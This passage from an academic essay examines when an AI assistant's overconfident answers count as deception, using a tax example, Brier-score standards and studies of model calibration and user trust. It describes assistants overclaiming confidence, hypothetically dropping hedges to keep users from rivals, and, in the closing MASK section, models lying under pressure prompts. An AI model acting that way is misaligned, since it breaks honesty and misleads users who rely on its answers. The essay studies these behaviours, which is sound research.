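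The philosopher Alfred Mele once mistakenly told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, and Mele thinks this was unintentional deception. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, replies that Mele only misled his son. People do say "you deceived me" in such cases, but Krstić thinks they are loosely using the word to mean "misled". He borrows an example from J. L. Austin to separate mistakes from accidents. A man who means to shoot his own donkey may confuse it with his neighbour's and shoot the wrong one, which is a mistake. Or he may aim at his own donkey, which moves as he fires, and hit his neighbour's by accident. Krstić doesn't count misleading someone in either way as deception. Someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia misleads by mistake, and someone who trips and sends a sad face instead of a smiling one misleads by accident.

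On this classification, the well-founded claim that proves false is a mistake, like the remark about Sydney, because the assistant produced the belief it meant to produce and that belief was false. Sincere overconfidence that proves false is a mistake for the same reason. But Krstić also describes a mistake as doing something wrong, which fits only the overconfident assistant. The assistant whose claim was well-founded did nothing wrong, and should give the next taxpayer the same answer if it has the same evidence. So even if neither reply is deceptive, we still need the evidence standard to tell them apart.

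Luck does matter to what the assistant should do next. Suppose it learns a week later that the expense isn't deductible. Its credence and the evidence now match the facts, so the taxpayer's credence of 0.95 is far too high by every standard. If the assistant can easily send a correction but doesn't, its silence might be deceptive even though the original reply wasn't. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, quotes Carson's view that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. A taxpayer who relies on an adviser probably has such an expectation. It is less clear what people expect of an assistant that may have no way to contact them again.

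### An underconfident speaker who is right

In this case the reply fails only the speaker standard. The taxpayer has moved towards the truth and holds the credence the evidence supports, so the disagreement is about whether deception can occur when the listener ends up closer to the truth. Wehofsits's condition allows for this, since it doesn't depend on whether the resulting belief is true. An assistant with a credence of 0.60 isn't convinced that the expense is deductible and presumably thinks its evidence too weak to justify 0.95.

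Krstić argues that true signals can deceive. A lawyer who has never had a case deceives a client by truthfully saying "I've never lost a case", because the client forms a false belief about the lawyer's record. The taxpayer's situation is different because the taxpayer has no false belief about the expense.

However, the taxpayer now falsely believes that the assistant is nearly sure. That could matter if they plan to consult it again, since they will expect it to mention any doubts it has. If they only want to know about this one expense, it is hard to see what they have lost.

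### Agreement over many claims

The disagreement about luck shrinks as claims accumulate. The change in expected inaccuracy, 0.6525 − 0.9r, is linear in r, so its average over many claims equals its value at the average r. When r is the truth value, the average r is the hit rate, the share of claims that prove true. Suppose the assistant gives its flat reply to 100 taxpayers with different questions, each taxpayer moves from 0.50 to 0.95, and 60 of the replies are true. The average change is

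0.60 × (−0.2475) + 0.40 × 0.6525 = +0.1125

which is the result for a single claim judged from a credence of 0.60. If the assistant had a credence of 0.60 in each answer, it was calibrated, and the speaker standard gives the same number. So does the evidence standard, if the evidence supported 0.60 each time.

A sincerely overconfident assistant doesn't fit this pattern. If it had a credence of 0.95 in all 100 answers, its result under the speaker standard stays at −0.2025 no matter how many are false. Over many claims, the truth standard comes to agree with the evidence standard if claims with 60% support prove true 60% of the time. The speaker standard agrees with them only when the speaker is calibrated or too slightly miscalibrated to change the result.

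This takes more than a handful of claims. The average change is an improvement whenever more than 72.5% of the claims prove true. If the true rate is 60%, the chance that eight or more of ten claims prove true is about 17%, and that result would make the overclaiming look helpful. With 100 claims, the chance that 73 or more prove true is below 1%.

These figures assume that the claims are right or wrong independently of each other. If a thousand taxpayers ask about the same kind of expense, and the same rule settles it for all of them, the assistant's replies are all true or all false, and the average change is either −0.2475 or +0.6525, the same as for one reply. A thousand human advisers would probably disagree with each other, which would bring the average closer to the middle. A single AI system that gives everyone the same answer offers much less protection against an extreme average.

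An acceptable average can also include many bad claims. Suppose half of the assistant's flat replies rest on evidence that supports 0.95 and half on evidence that supports 0.60. The hit rate should be 0.775, which gives an average change of −0.045, so the replies help on the whole. But the replies with weak evidence do harm, at +0.1125 each on average, and the assistant could have avoided that by adding "probably".

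### When true claims persuade more than false ones

All of this assumes that taxpayers respond in the same way to true and false answers. In practice they may know something that makes a false answer sound wrong. Suppose that 60% of the answers are true, as before, and that taxpayers move to 0.95 when the answer is true but only to 0.70 when it is false. A false answer now adds 0.24 to the taxpayer's Brier score instead of 0.6525, and the average change is

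0.60 × (−0.2475) + 0.40 × 0.24 = −0.0525

so the answers help. Judging every shift from a baseline of 0.60 would have given a different result. The shift to 0.95 scores +0.1125 from that baseline and the shift to 0.70 scores zero, for an average of +0.0675.

The gap between the two averages has a simple form. If Δ is the shift in a listener's credence, then

average change judged from the facts = average change judged from the hit rate − 2 × cov(t, Δ)

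where cov(t, Δ), the covariance, is positive when true claims move listeners more than false ones do, negative when they move them less, and zero when there is no difference on average. Here it is 0.06, which accounts for the difference of 0.12 between +0.0675 and −0.0525.

The covariance can also be negative. False answers might persuade people more because they offer a deduction the taxpayer hoped for. If taxpayers move to 0.95 on false answers and only to 0.70 on true ones, the average change is +0.165 when judged against the facts, but only +0.045 when every shift is judged against 0.60. An assistant that seemed mildly harmful based on its hit rate would do more than three times as much damage.

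It is debatable whether the assistant deserves credit when the covariance is positive. It gave the same flat reply each time, on evidence that supported 0.60, and the taxpayers' own knowledge protected them. With a more gullible audience, the same replies would have done harm on average. The average effect is a reasonable measure of what happened to the taxpayers, but a strange way to judge the assistant. Calculating it also requires measuring separately how far listeners move on true claims and on false ones.

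### A name for each mismatch

One way to avoid choosing a standard is to give a separate verdict under each. A claim that conveys more confidence than the speaker has would be insincere, one that conveys more than the evidence supports would be negligent, and one that moves the listener away from the facts would be misleading. Marsili already separates the blame for misreporting a credence from the blame for trying to induce an inaccurate one. Sobel also separates lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it, and damage, which depends on its consequences, so a lie needn't be deceptive and a deceptive message needn't be a lie.

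Separate names are useful mainly because the problems they name need different remedies. Better wording fixes insincerity but not a misjudgement of the evidence. When a careful claim proves false, the assistant may not need to change, but the taxpayer needs a correction.

"Negligent" is a poor name for the evidence mismatch because it is too mild for a knowing overclaim. "Unsupported" would cover all four situations in which the reply fails the evidence standard. "Misleading" is ambiguous, since the Supreme Court used it in *Omnicare* for a false impression about the basis of an opinion.

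The three mismatches also differ in what the taxpayer gets wrong. An insincere reply leaves them wrong about what the assistant thinks, an unsupported reply usually leaves them wrong about how good the assistant's grounds are, and a misleading reply leaves them wrong about the tax. People who argue over whether the reply was deceptive may therefore simply be thinking of different false beliefs.

Separate names are a better way to describe what went wrong, but they don't show how large a mismatch is. "Insincere" would apply to an assistant with a credence of 0.94 as well as to one with a credence of 0.10, so the label needs a number beside it. More seriously, when a rule forbids deception or a customer alleges it, somebody, such as a regulator, still has to decide which names count as deception. If any one is enough, seven of the eight situations are deceptive, including the well-founded claim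 that proves false. If all three are necessary, only the knowing overclaim that proves false is deceptive.

### Covert manipulation

A second option is to look at how the speaker produced the listener's credence, instead of comparing that credence with a baseline. This idea comes from a dispute about the boundary between deception and manipulation. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) distinguishes deception, which gives a person's judgment false inputs, from manipulation, which interferes with how that judgment works. Cohen's example is a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. The company hasn't told them anything false, even by implication, so Cohen calls this manipulation without deception.

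Overconfident answers are hard to place on either side of this boundary. Leaving out "probably" implies that the assistant has good grounds, so if it doesn't, the taxpayer has received false material. But a fluent, assured style might work more like the blue pill if people associate fluency with competence. The taxpayer's move from 0.50 to 0.95 could then be due partly to deception and partly to manipulation, and it would be very hard to tell how much was due to each.

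Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, reject Cohen's accounts of both. They argue that deception under uncertainty must manipulate the victim's response but needn't add a false premise to the victim's reasoning, and that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it. They conclude that deception under uncertainty is covert manipulation. In a passage Cohen quotes, they add that the manipulation must be purposeful, and that manipulation that isn't covert doesn't count as deception.

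On this view, whether the assistant in the tax example was deceptive depends on why it answered flatly and whether it hid the reason. If it left out "probably" because it predicted that a doubtful taxpayer would consult a rival, that looks like purposeful covert manipulation, even if the expense is deductible. A sincerely overconfident assistant that only wanted to inform the taxpayer would not be deceptive, whatever the evidence supported.

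A claim can also fail on this view even though it passes all three standards. Suppose the assistant is rightly 0.95 confident and the expense is deductible, but the assistant persuades the taxpayer by remarking that most of their colleagues claim the same thing. The remark is true but has no bearing on the rules, and the assistant chose it because people tend to copy their colleagues. The taxpayer ends up with the right credence for a bad reason. This is a gap in all three standards, because they compare only the credences before and after the claim.

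In a later paper, Cohen argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. In one of his counterexamples, a man in a bad mood is asked the way to the market and snaps "No clue!", though he knows the answer, because he wants to avoid a conversation. He has lied to the passer-by, but he hasn't studied them, played on their weaknesses or drawn them into a scheme. Cohen says the man hasn't manipulated them, but admits that this isn't decisive proof. The example is persuasive about the ordinary meaning of "manipulate", and it suggests that a view of deception based on manipulation would miss some simple lies.

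In another example, Nicole needs a shelf and asks her neighbour Isaac, who is recovering from a stroke, to build it. Her real aim is to restore his sense of worth, and she expects him to think she came for help. Cohen considers this covert manipulation but not deception, because neighbours have no duty to reveal their motives. Yet Isaac's credence that Nicole came mainly for the shelf is too high by all three standards, since Nicole knows the truth. If Cohen is right, failing every standard isn't enough for deception, and the listener must also have some claim to the truth on that point. A taxpayer who asks a direct question about tax clearly has such a claim.

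Krstić no longer defends the manipulation view. One reason, which Krstić gives in a paper on biological deception, is that philosophers still lack a satisfactory definition of manipulation. Cohen holds that manipulation is always intentional to some degree, so anyone who applies the view to an AI assistant also has to settle whether it has intentions.

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić instead argues that something is deceptive if it misleads and its function is to mislead. A hog-nosed snake that plays dead deceives its predators in this sense, without intending anything. He distinguishes a behaviour's function from its further results. If a swindler invents a dead uncle in Nigeria to get someone's money, the function of the lie is to make the victim believe in the uncle, and the money is a further result. A victim who believes the story is deceived even if they never pay. Likewise,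 an assistant's confident style might win users' approval, but the style would be deceptive only if its function was to mislead them.

This excludes honest mistakes without requiring intentions, but it still needs a baseline. By "mislead" Krstić means moving someone further from the truth or giving them a false representation, and he concedes that he can't define what counts as ending up misled in every situation. Suppose an assistant's style exists because it misleads people, and it leaves a taxpayer 0.95 confident that an expense is deductible when the evidence supports 0.60. If the expense is deductible, the taxpayer is closer to the truth about the tax but too confident for the evidence. Knowing why the style exists doesn't settle whether this taxpayer has been misled.

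## What has been measured: model confidence, user confidence and accuracy

The credences in the tax example are invented. To apply the three standards to a real assistant, researchers have to measure how often its answers are right, how confident users become after reading them, and how confident the assistant is. Accuracy is the easiest to measure if the questions have known answers, and researchers can measure users' confidence by asking them. The assistant's confidence is much harder to measure, because it isn't clear which number to use or whether a language model has a credence at all.

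### Four ways to estimate a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software running it picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities. Researchers commonly use four methods to get a degree of confidence from this process.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.45 and the other three have 0.05 each, the model's confidence in A is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers can average the probabilities of the words the model used,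 but Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) argue in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that this average reflects how fluent the text is more than how likely the answer is to be right.

Another method avoids that problem by showing the model a question with a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is true or false. The model's confidence, called P(True), is the probability it gives to "true" divided by the sum of the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false".

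Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is and take the number or phrase it gives, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. If 95 out of 100 answers name David Fincher, the model's confidence that he directed it is about 95%.

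The assistant told the taxpayer, without hedging, that an expense was deductible, and the taxpayer's credence rose from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a researcher applies all four methods to that reply and gets the results below, which are invented for this example.

| Method | Model confidence | Does 0.95 overshoot? | Change in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.97 | no | −0.2205 (better) |
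| Number the assistant states | 0.90 | yes | −0.1575 (better) |
| P(True) | 0.80 | yes | −0.0675 (better) |
| Agreement across samples (6 of 10) | 0.60 | yes | +0.1125 (worse) |

By the speaker standard, the reply passes both tests if the assistant's credence is the first number and fails both if it is the last.

Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods using expected calibration error. Researchers calculate this by sorting answers into bands by confidence, finding the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. On expert-level chemistry questions, GPT-4o was right between 29% and 39% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its calibration error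 was 57 percentage points with a method based on three sampled answers, 49 points when it stated its confidence along with each answer, and 16 points when it was asked, separately from answering, how many of ten questions it could get right.

### Whether any of these numbers is a belief

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, not as shorthand for a useful statistic. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own internal states, and a model could produce well-calibrated numbers without doing this, just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street conclude that language models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual methods might fail to detect credences even if models have them.

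The best evidence that models have credences comes from their internal activity. Researchers can train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from this activity, better than chance, whether a sentence the model is processing is true. The model must therefore contain some information about truth. But this information need not work like a belief, and even if it does, it need not come in degrees.

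A model's stated confidence is sampled like the rest of its text, so it may be 90% once and 80% the next time. But people also vary when asked twice, and an average over many attempts might still be informative. The experiments by Xu and colleagues raise a more serious problem. When they told models to answer as an expert or a layman, the stated confidence changed to fit the stereotype while accuracy stayed about the same. That confidence may have been the character's and not the model's own, though it is hard to say what "its own" would mean, since the helpful assistant is arguably another character the model has learned to play.

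Agreement across samples depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the lottery favours the likeliest tokens. Suppose "deductible" has a probability of 0.70 and "not deductible" has 0.30 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "deductible" becomes

0.70² ÷ (0.70² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.84

and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 0.60. The assistant's flat reply would pass the worsening test at the lower temperature and fail it at the higher one. It would be absurd if a user could make the assistant honest by turning a dial. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, which at least isn't arbitrary. They add that nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should match its credences, even at that setting.

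There is some evidence that counting a model's answers may not reveal its credence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of many kinds of miscalibration, describes models that were told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models could repeat this figure correctly, but when they simulated tosses, their token probabilities didn't match it. This suggests that a model can represent a probability without sampling in line with it.

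A more basic problem is that token probabilities apply to words rather than propositions. A probability of 0.75 for the token "A" is a prediction about text. It may depend both on whether A is the right answer and on how often "A" follows questions in that format.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A credence in a proposition shouldn't depend on who stated it, unless the speaker's identity is evidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether models meet this condition. They used six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options as an answer, sometimes in the assistant's turn and sometimes in the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer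 was correct.

Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 when the model stated a percentage and 26.8 when it chose from a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, whose weights aren't public, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared in arithmetic problems and open-ended questions.

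The model's "own" answers in the main experiment included some it would never have chosen, because the researchers put all four options into the assistant's part of the conversation. A model may reasonably infer that there was some reason for an unexpected answer attributed to it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly explain the result as the model trusting whatever process produced its answer. This explanation can't justify the numbers, because only one of the four options is correct and coherent credences would therefore sum to 100%. The totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own, and between about 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

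The effect is large enough to change the result in the tax example. If P(True) is 0.80 when the reply appears as the assistant's own, a 16-point drop makes it 0.64 when the reply appears as the taxpayer's, and the flat reply then fails the worsening test that it passed at 0.80.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's, because this produces better-calibrated confidence estimates. This is sensible for predicting when a model will be wrong, but questionable for measuring the credence on which the speaker standard depends. A sincerely overconfident speaker is poorly calibrated by definition. If researchers always treat the best-calibrated estimate as the assistant's real credence, they will seldom find sincere overconfidence, and the same unhedged answers will look insincere. The speaker standard would then give much the same results as the truth standard applied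 over many claims, but only because of how researchers chose the measure.

### How well stated confidence predicts accuracy

Researchers can check stated confidence against the facts, whatever it represents. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model went through the set three times, giving each answer with a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

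The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If a model's actual score is lower than this, its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if confidence always equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
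| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' stated confidence clearly helped distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. That is a poor benchmark, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, which is worse. Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by stating its overall accuracy each time. It was also one of the newer models, so a recent release date didn't guarantee good calibration.

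The benchmark is of little use for applying the speaker standard because, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge, a stated probability may partly reflect the prompt's wording rather than the model's underlying uncertainty. The taxpayer in our example also never sees a probability, because the assistant just says that the expense is deductible.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. One set, LifeEval, comes close to measuring the evidence standard directly. In it, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given only the person's sex and an age they have already reached, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.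 Official US life tables supply the actual probability for any guess, so a researcher can compare the model's confidence with the credence the evidence supports without knowing when any particular person dies.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too little to difficulty.

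These averages combine two types of model with very different results. For the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, stated confidence averaged 53.5% and the actual probability averaged 54.2%. For the six ordinary chat models, the averages were 66.5% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. An assistant can therefore meet the evidence standard, at least on questions this simple. Tax questions are harder to assess because no table gives the probability that a set of rules supports a deduction.

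### Whether hedges match model confidence

Researchers use the term "faithful calibration" when the confidence an answer's wording conveys matches the model's own confidence. This is close to the speaker standard.

To turn phrases like "it's likely that" into numbers, Terranova and colleagues asked people in seven languages how confident an AI seemed in answers containing such phrases, and used their replies to score the hedges that models produced. They compared these hedges with stated percentages, answer-token probabilities and agreement across ten samples in 23 versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On multiple-choice questions, answer-token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across samples, hedges and stated percentages, in that order. So these models contained more reliable information about their own accuracy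 than their wording conveyed.

Token probabilities aren't always better calibrated than the confidence a model expresses in words. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, both measures did poorly, but hedges had a lower calibration error (0.49) than average token probabilities (0.54). Michael and colleagues found that for GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. This may be because these models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model's written reasoning has concluded that the answer is C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow as its final answer, however weak the reasoning was.

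Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way. If an assistant said "perhaps" only when its confidence was high, a listener could learn to interpret it correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. For each sentence, they measured model confidence as the share of further sampled answers that didn't contradict it. They averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a given hedge, such as "I think", to find what the hedge meant for that model.

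Within one set of questions, these meanings were fairly stable. On average, the confidence behind a sentence differed from the usual value for its hedge by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the meanings from one set of questions to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The meanings were also close together, so "probably" and "possibly" might indicate almost the same confidence.

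Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a consistent order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, because the ranking included "no hedge" as an option. When Liu and Cohan removed that option, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A taxpayer can therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedged, but not much from which hedge it used. Even that may depend on the instructions, since a model might not hedge at all unless told to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models hedge little because they favour sounding helpful and decisive. It also describes a study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation.

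*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models were poor at expressing reliable confidence through hedges, but that carefully designed prompts made the results competitive with other methods. Liu and Cohan tried telling a model that it has good access to its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this made hedges fit human interpretations better, but Liu and Cohan found that it made the model's hedges differ even less from one another in sampled confidence. A hedge that sounds right to people may therefore still be only loosely connected to what the model would say if asked again.

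### What users believe after reading an answer

None of these studies shows how confident a listener becomes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured user confidence, model confidence and accuracy on the same questions. It used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 short-answer trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. Model confidence was the answer-token probability for the multiple-choice questions and P(True) for the trivia questions.

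The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They didn't see the model's confidence. In the main comparison, 122 participants read default explanations, which the researchers got by giving the model its answer and asking it to explain. The other 179 read explanations the model had written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths.

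The table gives the calibration error (lower is better) and the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, users with default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
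| Calibration error, users with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, users with default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| AUC, users with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although model confidence separated them fairly well. Each model could have supplied a number that would have helped users, but its explanation didn't convey it. A defender of the evidence standard can count that number as part of the evidence available to the developer, like a file that an adviser could have opened, without deciding whether the model has credences.

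The calibration results are less uniform. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, users' error was much larger than the model's and came mainly from overconfidence. For GPT-4o the difference was only 0.024, and the two errors went in different directions. The researchers spread the trivia questions evenly over four bands of P(True) from 0 to 1, so the model's average confidence must have been roughly 0.5, yet 63% of its answers were right, which makes it a real case of the underconfident speaker. A user who gave every answer a credence of 0.63 would have matched the model's accuracy but exceeded its confidence by about 0.13 on average. That user would be too confident by the speaker standard, but their average credence would be exactly right by the truth standard applied over all the answers.

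Some of the users' overconfidence also comes from the choice of questions. To get a spread of model confidence, the researchers included more low-confidence questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o answered 85% of questions correctly in a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% in the study. GPT-3.5 answered 63% and 55% correctly, and PaLM 2's accuracy was almost the same on both sets. Someone who expected GPT-4o to do as well as it normally does on trivia would have looked overconfident in this study even if the explanations had not misled them.

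The study also has no measure of q0, because Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability only after participants had read the answer and the explanation. The results therefore show whether users ended up too confident (the overshoot test) but not whether reading the explanation made them less accurate than before (the worsening test).

### Matching the wording to model confidence

Changing the wording strongly affected participants' confidence. They were more confident after "I am somewhat sure" than after "I am not sure", and more confident still after "I am sure". This held for all three models.

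Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording matched model confidence. They used two thresholds to assign the unsure wording to low confidence, "somewhat sure" to the middle range and "sure" to high confidence. They kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the wording this rule would have chosen. Calibration and discrimination both improved for every model, as the table shows. With GPT-4o, users were better calibrated than the model.

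This is a simulation based on real ratings, because no participant used an assistant whose hedges tracked its confidence. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, which probably makes the method look better than it is. But averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more confident or less confident, gave similar results.

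On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. Matched wording didn't make these answers more accurate. Participants could tell more easily when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to find the right answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A taxpayer who reads "I'm not sure" is in a better position, because they can pay an adviser or leave the expense off the return.

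All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently, but later studies suggest that the basic problem remains. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou report that people depend too heavily on overconfident models in several languages. Reviewing other user studies, they add that people rely more on a model when it seems human or gives explanations, and that one study found more trust when a model expressed medium uncertainty. If that last finding is general, a developer might be able to increase trust in an assistant by making it hedge a little, whether or not the hedges matched the model's confidence.

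### Confidence conveyed and confidence read in

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident even when the stated certainty was the same. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) raised confidence more than short ones (24 to 34 words), which raised it more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help participants judge the answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

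It seems likely that users took the additional length as a sign of knowledge and read more confidence into the answer than its wording conveyed. If the additional text had given them good reasons to become more confident, they should also have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The wording of an answer also conveys a range of confidence rather than a single number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that most research on how models express uncertainty overlooks how people actually communicate and interpret it. Terranova and colleagues address part of this gap. They asked ten people per language to read 80 answers each and give the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The average range in English ran from 0.39 to 0.61, and for some phrases people gave ranges that didn't overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest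 phrases than most others did, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones.

The true variation may be wider, because the researchers excluded people who gave very low figures for strong phrases or very high figures for weak ones. They wanted to remove careless participants, but this could also have removed people who understood the phrases unusually. In Hindi they excluded three of the ten participants.

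Terranova and colleagues asked how confident the AI seemed, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely its answer was to be correct. A reader may think an assistant sounds 70% sure and still be 95% sure that it is right, perhaps because they expect AI systems to be modest. Neither team asked the same reader both questions, so the experiments can't show how much of users' overconfidence comes from the AI's wording and how much from their assumptions about the AI.

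The distinction affects each standard differently. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.70, which the evidence supports, and says that the expense is "probably" deductible. Most readers take "probably" to mean about 0.70. But the assistant also adds four paragraphs of largely irrelevant tax rules, which impress a taxpayer enough to raise their credence from 0.50 to 0.95.

The taxpayer's credence is too high by the speaker standard, but whether the assistant attempted to deceive depends on the credence it expected to induce. If it expected the taxpayer to stop at 0.70, it expected to do no epistemic damage, in Krauss's terms, and the damage it did was accidental. Accident becomes a weaker excuse once the effect of length is well known. A developer who has read the research and still prefers long answers can predict that many users will end up more confident than "probably" conveys, even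 if the model predicts nothing.

The evidence standard is mainly concerned with what the four paragraphs imply about the assistant's grounds. Readers may reasonably take a detailed discussion of the rules as a sign that the assistant found detailed support for its answer. If it didn't, the explanation overstates the evidence, even though the word "probably" is accurate. A reaction shared by most readers would show this overstatement because it is part of the impression the answer gives, but one taxpayer's eccentric reading would not.

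If the expense isn't deductible, 0.4125 of the 0.6525 rise in the taxpayer's Brier score comes from what they read into the answer beyond "probably". The truth standard counts that part in full, like the rest, even if the assistant couldn't have foreseen it.

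## Which standard AI tests, training and rules apply

Testing what users believe requires a new group of people for every new model, so developers mostly test models without users. They compare a model's answer with something easier to obtain, such as its other answers, a known correct answer or a document. Each comparison applies one of the three standards, usually in an all-or-nothing form that ignores degrees of confidence.

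### What a model says under pressure

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) applies the speaker standard. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of "honesty" measure accuracy instead, so a model can seem more honest just by learning more facts.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal, such as a favourable press release. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If these answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model works out what each response implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results.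 The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. Whether the belief is true affects only a separate accuracy score.

GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, but the results show why accuracy and honesty need separate scores.

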